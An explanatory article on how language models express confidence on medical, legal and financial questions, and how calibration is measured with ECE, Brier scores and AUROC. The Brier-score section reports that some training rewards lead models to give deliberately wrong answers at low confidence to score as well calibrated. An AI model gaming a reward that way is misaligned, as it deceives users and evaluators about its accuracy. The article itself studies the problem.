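# Overconfidence and miscalibration of language models on uncertain professional questions

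## Confidence and uncertainty in professional answers

Language models are computer programs that generate text, and people now ask them questions they once took to a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. The answer usually comes with some signal of the model's confidence, which may be a percentage, a word such as "probably", or an internal probability that the user never sees. A model is calibrated when this confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

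Calibration alone does not tell a user which answers to doubt. A model that attaches 90% to everything, and is right 90% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and gives no help in finding the wrong tenth. For that, confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Developers publish little about either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked through the public reports on nine recent model families, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports gave results on dozens of tests of ability and safety, and none gave a calibration figure. (The two researchers describe their review as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases.)

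### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

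Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36, the product of the three. Length alone can make this product small, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which is 0.71 here.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions; it may follow one question with another. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and then reward the kinds of response that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

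Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction training and RLHF make calibration worse even where they raise accuracy. The evidence they cite is OpenAI's report on GPT-4, a 2023 model, which is a reason to test current models but doesn't show that they have the same problem. They also cite a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and coworkers that instruction-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

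### The signals of confidence

In an invented example, a doctor asks a model what daily dose of an antibiotic to give an adult whose kidneys work at half the normal rate. The standard dose is 1,000 mg, and the right dose for this patient is 500 mg. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and answers "500 mg". Someone who wants to know how confident the model is could look in four places.

- Token probability. At the point where the number appears, the model assigns 0.99 to "500". That looks like near certainty, but the reasoning above it already contains the words "so the dose must be halved", and after those words hardly any other number fits. If the doctor had asked for the number alone, the probability might have been 0.6.
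- Stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized confidence". The doctor asks for a percentage and the model outputs "90%". This figure is generated text like the rest of the answer. Nothing in the procedure forces it to equal the token probability, or any success rate that anyone has measured.
- Answer agreement. The doctor runs the same question ten times. Six runs end at 500 mg, three at 1,000 mg and one at 750 mg, so agreement on 500 mg is 60%. (Whoever counts has to group answers by meaning: "half a gram a day" is a vote for 500 mg.)
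- Behaviour. The answer ends with advice to confirm the dose with a pharmacist. In another run the model might decline to give a dose at all, which is called abstention. A warning of this kind is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers, and a model that adds it to every dosing answer has told the doctor nothing.

The same answer has now appeared with 99%, 90% and 60% confidence, and with a hedge. The answer is correct, but that doesn't show which expression of confidence was best, because calibration is a property of many answers, not one. Testing whether the model is right nine times in ten when it states 90% would require a large set of dosing questions.

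The signals conflict partly because they describe different things. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), treats uncertainty as a property of the question and confidence as a property of one particular answer. In this sense, the spread of the ten runs over three doses is uncertainty, and the "90%" is confidence in 500 mg. A model can be highly uncertain about a question and still express high confidence in one answer.

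Users, and programs that act on a model's output, generally see only the text, so they rely on the model's stated confidence and behaviour. Developers and some systems built on top of a model can also see token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that one signal can be well calibrated while another from the same model is not, and that either can be the well-calibrated one. It therefore means little to say that a model "is overconfident" without specifying the signal.

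### Four reasons for being unsure

A good adviser who is unsure does different things depending on why.

- The model lacks a fact that others know. The dose for reduced kidney function is in the drug's official labelling, but the model's training did not fix it reliably. A good adviser looks it up.
- The question leaves out needed information. Suppose the doctor never mentions the kidneys. No amount of pharmacology then picks out 500 mg over 1,000 mg, and a good adviser asks.
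- Professionals disagree. A company wants to know whether it may deduct a certain payment from its taxable income. The statute is ambiguous, two federal appeals courts have read it in opposite ways, and the Supreme Court has not taken up the point. Two competent tax lawyers with the same file in front of them can reach different answers, which makes this an unsettled question. A good adviser reports the disagreement and explains what each side rests on.
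- The outcome has not happened yet. A saver asks whether UK inflation will be below 3% at the end of 2027. Nobody has the answer, and a good adviser gives a probability.

A bare "60%" could reflect any of these reasons for uncertainty, and mistaking one for another wastes effort or does harm. Searching for the 2027 inflation figure is useless. Recommending a dose with 60% confidence is worse when a single question about the patient's kidneys would settle the matter. Several reasons can also apply at once. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model's answers about the side effects of a new experimental drug may vary from run to run both because several answers are possible and because the model has little reliable data.

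### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own limits, and better data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the matter itself, so it remains however much the model learns. Uncertainty about a drug dose that the model has only half learned is epistemic. If a dosing question omits the patient's kidney function, the resulting uncertainty counts as aleatoric, since even a perfect model could not resolve it from the words given. Uncertainty about future inflation is also largely aleatoric, at least for a forecaster who already uses all the available data.

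Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or irreducible depends on the analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. People normally treat the result as chance, but someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict it better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. Similarly, uncertainty about the missing kidney function is irreducible for a model that sees only the prompt, but it disappears when the doctor replies with the value.

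Disagreement among professionals is harder to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies "conflicting annotations", meaning different labels that people gave to the same item, as aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data. This seems fine for careless labels or unclear wording. It is a poor description of a split between two appeals courts that have each published their reasons, and that split is not irreducible, because the Supreme Court could resolve it next term. Calling it epistemic does not work well either, because the question would remain open even for a model with perfect recall of every statute and judgment. Some medical disagreements are even less a matter of missing knowledge, because they depend on how a patient weighs a few extra months of life against the burden of treatment.

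Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense match aleatoric uncertainty with abstention, and epistemic uncertainty with retrieval or more training. This is too coarse for professional advice. An explanation of the disagreement would help the company with the disputed deduction more than a refusal would, and the doctor who didn't mention kidney function needs to be asked about it. The distinction also matters when interpreting varied answers. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model can know the answer and still produce varied responses, because the question is ambiguous or several phrasings are equally correct. Low agreement among answers to the tax question might therefore reflect ignorance of the law or quite good knowledge of both sides.

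Several recent papers find the two categories inadequate for language models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls them "too crude". *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how the model picks tokens. It also cites Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), who argue that the classical definitions contradict each other in open-ended conversation. Liu and colleagues sort uncertainty by whether it comes from the input, the reasoning, the model's learned parameters or the final prediction. Neither list has a separate category for expert disagreement. Such disagreement also makes it hard to decide what a study should count as a right answer.

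### How professions grade their certainty

Doctors, tax lawyers and forecasters had to express uncertainty long before language models existed, and each group has its own conventions.

In medicine the most widely used scale is GRADE, which over 100 organisations have adopted. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out the procedure for Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews. Reviewers rate the whole body of evidence on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies normally starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

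- risk of bias in the studies
- results that conflict without explanation
- evidence that bears only indirectly on the question
- imprecise estimates
- signs that some results went unpublished

They can also raise it, mostly for non-randomised studies, for instance when the effect is very large.

The certainty rating then determines the wording of the finding. In a sample table on giving probiotics to children who take antibiotics, diarrhoea fell from 22.3% to 8.9% among children under five. The evidence is of moderate certainty, so the comment is that probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea. Among older children, it fell from 11.2% to 9%. The certainty there is low, so the comment is that probiotics "may" decrease it.

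GRADE ratings describe how close an estimate probably is to the true effect, which is different from a model's confidence in its answer. A model can be right to be 99% confident that the evidence is of low certainty. The GRADE handbook (2013), which GRADE is now replacing with a newer edition, also distinguishes certainty about an effect from the strength of a recommendation. In its example, high-quality trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for a type of advanced lung cancer extends patients' lives by a few months on average, but a guideline panel may still recommend it only weakly because patients differ on whether the gain is worth the side effects. The handbook also accepts that trained raters will sometimes legitimately disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

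US tax lawyers use a set of standard phrases ranked by confidence. The federal regulation *Substantial understatement of income tax*, in the eCFR, defines two of them. A position is "more likely than not" correct when it has a greater than 50% chance of being upheld. "Substantial authority" is a lower standard with no set percentage, and it requires the legal authorities for a position to be substantial in relation to those against it. More than one position on the same item can meet this standard, so, except in tax shelter cases, two taxpayers could treat the same payment in opposite ways and both avoid a 20% penalty on the tax they turn out to owe.

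"Should" is stronger than "substantial authority" or "more likely than not", and no statute defines it. *Tax Opinion Practice* (Rothman, 2011) describes it as significantly above "more likely than not" but with a real risk of being wrong; only "will" ranks higher. Lawyers are reluctant to put numbers on these phrases. Wood LLP's *How Tax Opinions Help* unofficially gives about 40% for "substantial authority" and about 60% for "should", which is lower than the everyday sense of the word might suggest. The SEC's *Legality and Tax Opinions in Registered Offerings* allows counsel to write "should" or "more likely than not" in documents for investors when the law is missing, conflicting or in serious doubt. SEC staff then expect counsel to explain why they cannot give a "will" opinion and to describe the degree of uncertainty.

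Rothman also reports a disagreement among practitioners that applies equally to a model told to give a percentage. Some hold that either a legal proposition or its opposite must be more likely, so a lawyer can always give a "more likely than not" opinion for one of them. Others think that some issues are too close to call and that the honest answer is "I just don't know", and Rothman leans toward this view. If three possible readings have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, even the most likely one doesn't meet the "more likely than not" standard.

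Financial forecasters mostly use ranges. *AT Section 301*, a standard from the US audit regulator, PCAOB, lets a company present a forecast as a single figure or as a range within which it reasonably expects the result to fall. The standard does not give a probability for "reasonably expects". Central banks have often gone further with fan charts, which draw bands of stated probability around a central path. In April 2026, however, the Bank of England dropped its single forecast because of the Iran war and published three scenarios, Reuters (2026) reported. Nobody can check scenarios like these for calibration unless the forecaster attaches probabilities to them. By July the Bank again had a central projection, and its *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) described inflation risks as "tilted to the upside".

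Fan charts can be checked for calibration by counting how often the outcome landed inside each band. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) compared the Bank of England's fan charts with their own statistical estimates and found the inflation charts relatively well calibrated and the economic growth charts less so.

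## How calibration is measured

Researchers can test a language model much as Aikman and colleagues tested the Bank of England's fan charts, by counting how often answers given at each level of confidence are right. They need two things for every question: a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and a verdict $y_i$, which is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $C$ and $Y$ be the confidence and the verdict for a question picked at random. The model is calibrated if

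$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every confidence } c \text{ that it uses.}$$

The bar means "given that", so the formula requires 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence to be right, 95% of those given with 95% confidence, and so on. This applies to all the questions the model might face, but a test covers only a sample of them.

The verdicts come from an answer key, and grading mistakes can pass for miscalibration. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had people check 200 automatic grades on answers from Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024. The people agreed with 195 of them. In the other five the software had marked a correct mathematical answer wrong because of its formatting, and errors in that direction make any model look more overconfident than it is. (Where experts disagree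 about the answer, the key itself is open to dispute, which a later section takes up.)

A single hypothetical test can illustrate all the measures. A model answers 100 dosing questions. It states 95% confidence on 80 of them and gets 68 of those right. It states 70% confidence on the other 20 and gets 12 of those right. Its accuracy is 80% and its mean confidence is 90%, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

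### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The researcher groups answers with similar confidence into bins and draws one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The dosing model has two points, one at 95% confidence and 85% accuracy, the other at 70% confidence and 60% accuracy. Both are 10 percentage points below the diagonal. One point represents 80 answers and the other 20, but the diagram doesn't show this unless the researcher adds the counts.

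Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a single number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|a_m - \bar{c}_m\bigr|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $N$ the number of answers, $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$, $a_m$ the accuracy in that bin and $\bar{c}_m$ the mean confidence in it. For the dosing model,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.8 \times |0.85 - 0.95| + 0.2 \times |0.60 - 0.70| = 0.10.$$

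ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A model that was underconfident by 10 points in both bins would also get 0.10, so showing overconfidence also requires the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and verdict:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

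A right answer at 95% costs 0.0025 and a wrong one at 95% costs 0.9025. At 70% the costs are 0.09 and 0.49. The dosing model therefore gets

$$\frac{68(0.0025) + 12(0.9025) + 12(0.09) + 8(0.49)}{100} = 0.160,$$

and the 12 wrong answers at 95% account for about two thirds of it.

The reason for squaring is that it rewards honesty. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected cost is

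$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

The last term disappears only when $c = p$, so the model does best by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition. The plain distance $|c - y|$ lacks this property. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected distance of 0.48, while stating 100% gives 0.40, so the model gets a better score by exaggerating its confidence.

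When a model chooses the answer as well as the confidence, it can avoid any penalty, even under a proper scoring rule, by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues show that some reward schemes used in training do lead models to answer some questions wrongly in order to be well calibrated on them. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy beside it.

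The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and an identity that Murphy published in 1973 separates them. With $a$ for overall accuracy,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}(\bar{c}_m - a_m)^2 \;-\; \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}(a_m - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a).$$

The decomposition is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence. The first sum, reliability, is a penalty for miscalibration. The second, resolution, is a credit for sorting the answers into bins whose accuracies differ. The last term depends only on how many answers were right. For the dosing model, the three terms are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.16, so the penalty and the credit cancel.

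### AUROC and confident errors

AUROC measures discrimination directly. Take every pair made of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_1 N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

$N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The dosing model has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 68 × 8 = 544 of them and the lower confidence in 12 × 12 = 144. The other 912 are ties, which each count as half. The result is (544 + 456) / 1,600 = 0.625, slightly better than chance.

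*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) includes half credit for ties in its definition. This matters a lot for stated confidence, because models reuse a handful of round numbers, so ties are common. Without the half credit, the dosing model would score 0.34 and appear worse than guessing.

The rate of confident errors is the simplest measure and probably the closest to what a hospital or law firm worries about. For a threshold $\tau$,

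$$\mathrm{CE}_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]\,(1 - y_i).$$

At a confidence threshold of $\tau = 0.9$, the dosing model makes 12 confident errors in 100 answers, or 12%. Papers use different denominators, and the same 12 errors are 15% of the 80 confident answers and 60% of the 20 wrong answers, so readers have to check the denominator before comparing two studies. Researchers also choose the threshold, which should depend on how much harm an error would do.

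### A low ECE from a useless signal

Two variants of this example keep the same 100 answers and change only the stated confidence. The first uses 80% for every question, and the second lowers the two original levels to 85% and 60%.

| | 95% or 70% | Always 80% | 85% or 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.150 |
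| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Confident errors at 0.9 | 12% | 0% | 0% |

The constant 80% has a perfect ECE, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check. A pharmacist with time to check 20 answers would have to choose them at random, and would catch 4 of the 20 errors on average. With the original overconfident model, the pharmacist could check the 20 answers at 70% and catch 8. The two signals have the same Brier score, because the constant one avoids a calibration penalty of 0.01 but loses a credit of the same size. Only AUROC is higher for the more useful signal. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this problem, so it reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together.

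The variant with 85% and 60% shows why discrimination may be more basic than calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that rescaling confidences without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on that order. Anyone with a few hundred scored answers can repair the calibration by lowering 95% to 85%, but if a model gives every answer the same confidence, no rescaling can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

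Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense nevertheless consider AUROC less useful for deployment, because it doesn't test whether the stated confidence matches how often the answers are correct. This is a real limitation for a user who sees one answer marked 95% and has no others to rank it against. A developer who can rescale the scores should care most about discrimination, which AUROC measures, but a user who takes them at face value also needs calibration.

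Ghosh and colleagues compared two confidence signals from Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. The first was stated confidence, which the model chose from five phrases and the researchers converted into calibrated probabilities. The second was how much the model's answers agreed over ten runs. Using ten bins, stated confidence had the better expected calibration error (ECE), 0.033 against 0.068, because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never went above 50%. Agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

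Training can also lower ECE without raising AUROC. This happened when Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, with a reward for right answers minus a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the verdict on its answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The model had shifted its confidence among a few values it used often, which brought confidence closer to accuracy on average but did not make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

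### Small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero on a finite test. Suppose that such a model is right about 90% of the time and answers 100 questions, spread evenly over four bins that all have confidence close to 90%. Each bin holds 25 answers. By chance, the accuracy in a bin varies around 0.9 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{25}} = 0.06,$$

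and its average distance from 0.9, in either direction, is about 0.05. Because ECE takes absolute values, a lucky bin does not cancel an unlucky one, and the expected ECE is also about 0.05. With 20 bins of five answers it would be about 0.12. With 10,000 questions in four bins it would fall to about 0.005.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. They found that it is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to show that a model has become well calibrated. In their simulations, tests with fewer than 500 samples reliably detected only miscalibration above 10%, and detecting 2% miscalibration required more than 10,000 samples. These figures apply only roughly to language models, because the simulated confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1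 and the error measure used squared gaps rather than absolute ones. Still, many tests of professional questions have a few hundred items, and an ECE of 0.04 on such a test is weak evidence of any miscalibration.

Showing that a model is overconfident takes fewer questions than estimating its ECE precisely. If the dosing model's confidences were accurate, it would get 90 of the 100 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. It got 80, more than three standard deviations below that. So 100 questions are enough to show that this model is overconfident, but far too few to tell an ECE of 0.03 from one of 0.05.

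Researchers have several ways to limit the bias. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes it to using the same answers both to estimate each bin's accuracy and to measure the gap, and proposes measuring the gap on held-out answers. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models that flag harmful content, pools its data sets before computing ECE and adds bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by recomputing ECE on many random resamples of the data. These intervals show the scatter but don't remove the upward bias. A simple extra check is to simulate a perfectly calibrated model with the same number of questions and the same confidences, and report the ECE it would get by chance.

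### Choosing the bins

The choice of bins also changes the result. The comparison by Ghosh and colleagues included a third signal from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. With ten bins, the probe's ECE was 0.034, almost equal to the 0.033 for stated confidence. With 15 bins, the same answers gave 0.050 for the probe and 0.037 for stated confidence, which made stated confidence look clearly better.

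Narrow bins hold few answers, so the accuracy measured in each is noisy. Wide bins can hide errors, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. If a model states 90% confidence on 50 questions and 70% on another 50, and gets 80% of each set right, two bins give an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 and a single bin gives zero. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a number of bins that minimises an upper bound on the bias.

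Most papers use 10 or 15 bins of equal width, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. These suit language models badly because the models mostly state high confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematical problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Nearly all answers then fall into the top one or two bins, and ECE becomes little more than mean confidence minus accuracy. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers, had consistently less bias. For stated confidence, it is often even simpler to make one group for each number the model uses, as in the dosing example.

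A single ECE can also mask good calibration on one kind of question and poor calibration on another. In *Safety-Flag*, the token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, had an overall ECE of 0.368, but the ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, which the model often flagged by mistake. A pooled ECE for a medical or legal test may hide a similar split, for example between common and rare conditions.

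### Why harder tests show more overconfidence

A model's overconfidence depends on the questions as well as on the model. At 100% accuracy overconfidence is impossible, and at 0% any confidence at all is too much. Between these extremes, the result depends on how far confidence falls as questions get harder, and it tends to fall too little. After their confidence training, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on two sets of mathematical problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. (Medical questions show a similar effect, which the next section reports.)

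Test designers can create the effect unintentionally. Suppose someone finds the 100 dosing questions too easy and removes half of the ones the model got right at each confidence level, chosen at random. That leaves 46 answers at 95%, of which 34 are right, and 14 at 70%, of which 6 are right. Accuracy drops to 67% while mean confidence stays at 89%, so overconfidence and ECE rise from 0.10 to 0.225. The model has not changed, and its AUROC is still 0.625. Some popular tests consist of questions that their makers picked because models fail them, and a large ECE on such a test is weak evidence of how the model does on ordinary questions.

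ECE can fall as a model becomes more accurate, even if the model gets no better at spotting its own errors. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.25 when it is right 70% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 90% of the time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. When ECE falls from one model generation to the next, accuracy and AUROC therefore need to be checked before concluding that the newer model has better self-knowledge.

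### What developers report

All of these measures need only a confidence and a verdict for each question, and developers already collect the verdicts to calculate accuracy. Yet none of the nine reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed gives a calibration figure. (Besides the three models named earlier, the reports cover DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3.) OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration results, but later releases dropped the practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the omission to convention, since calibration would be easy to measure on multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematical and coding tests. They propose that leaderboards add a calibration column and that reviewers of papers treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in method. If that column showed only ECE, a model could rank first by stating its average accuracy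 as its confidence on every question, a weakness they acknowledge.

Two system cards from September 2026 discuss related topics but do not measure calibration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on honesty and hallucinations, but its table of contents lists nothing on calibration. It reports results on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge in 41 topics without web access. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

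This score partly reflects self-knowledge, because answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. But it cannot show whether 90% confidence means 90% accuracy, and very different models can get the same score. A model that answers 57% of questions correctly and abstains on the rest scores 0.57, as does one that answers every question and gets 21.5% wrong. The card also reports the shares of right, wrong and abstained answers, which helps distinguish such models.

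OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures factual errors by rerunning conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. It reports how often the model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one, and finds that both rates are lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The conversations are unusually difficult, and neither rate takes the model's confidence into account.

Outside researchers have filled some of the gap, but their results are hard to combine. *MSQA* (2026), a set of short factual questions from many languages and cultures, reports an ECE of 0.341 for GPT-5.2-high, 0.391 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 0.682 for Qwen3-Next. Most of the models tested were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. The paper calls GPT-5.2-high's calibration "reasonable", which is fair only in comparison with the other models, because its average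 gap of 34 points between confidence and accuracy is more than three times that of the dosing model. On questions about mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.27 for Gemini 3 and less than half that for GPT-5.2, even though Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model in the test.

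## Stated confidence on medical questions with a known answer

Medical exams have an official answer to every question, which makes them convenient for testing stated confidence. The results depend heavily on how researchers ask models for their confidence.

### Ways of asking for confidence

Studies differ first in when they ask.

- Most simply, the model gives its answer and its confidence in the same reply. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a prompt of this kind, which requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct.
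- Some researchers wait for the answer, send it back with the question in a second turn, and ask for a rating.
- *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* had models rate, before answering, how likely they were to produce an accurate and relevant response. This measures expected success on a question, since there is no answer yet to be confident in.
- On multiple-choice questions, the model can also divide 100% among the options.

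Models asked in a second turn to rate an answer tend to report more confidence when it appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw a question with a possible answer, which appeared either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's. On a percentage scale, confidence averaged 18 points higher when the answer looked like the model's own. On a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers, it averaged 27 points higher. The difference varied a lot between models. On the percentage scale, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. Each model rated every option, right and wrong, under both conditions, so better answers can't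 explain the higher confidence.

Kim and Kang also asked five small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3-8B, to rate answers without telling them where the answers came from. The models' confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it changed with how a correct answer was written.

The scale and the wording of the prompt also affect stated confidence. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick mostly chose round numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, and using other scales, such as coarser or shifted ones, changed this pattern. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence was less stable when the researchers reworded the request for confidence (0.913 on their robustness measure) than when they reworded the request for the answer (0.986). *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), whose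 models include Llama 2 from 2023, reports that opening a prompt with a short critical or approving cue raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probabilities. Telling the models to match their confidence to those probabilities made no significant difference.

More recent models may be less sensitive to wording. *Look It Up* (2025) tested two wordings of the request with GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model on 100 questions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that the order of the scores is fairly stable, but it is weaker evidence that their level is, because a wording that added ten points to every score would still give a correlation of 1.

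### Exam questions and the models of 2023 and 2024

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. They took 655 questions from 2023 licensing examinations in five specialties and had GPT-4 reword each one twice, for a total of 1,965. The rewordings repeat the same questions, so the effective sample is closer to 655. The models stated their confidence by dividing 100% among the four answer options.

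Average confidence across all 12 models was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. The abstract gives the gap for individual models as 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, but the paper's table shows a wider range. Llama-3-70B had a gap of 5.9 points, and four models (GPT-3.5, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama OpenBio) had slightly higher confidence on wrong answers than on right ones.

Omar and colleagues conclude that gaps this small cannot separate safe answers from dangerous ones. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because 5 points is a lot if a model's confidence hardly varies and very little if it varies widely. Their standard deviations fill in the missing piece. GPT-4o's gap was 5.4 points, with standard deviations of 16.1 points on right answers and 14.3 on wrong ones. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, then

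$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{5.4}{\sqrt{16.1^2 + 14.3^2}}\right) \approx 0.60,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The same estimate gives 0.59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.57 for Llama-3-70B, so the conclusion holds up.

Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, measured AUROC directly and got almost the same values for these three models (0.604, 0.600 and 0.572). They tested 48 models from 2024 or earlier on 300 questions from the American College of Gastroenterology's 2022 self-assessment. The questions are behind a paywall, so developers probably did not train on them. Each model answered and rated its confidence from 0 to 10 in one reply. o1-mini had the highest AUROC, at 0.626. Mean confidence was between 8.0 and 9.6 for every model, although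 accuracy ranged from 30% to 82%.

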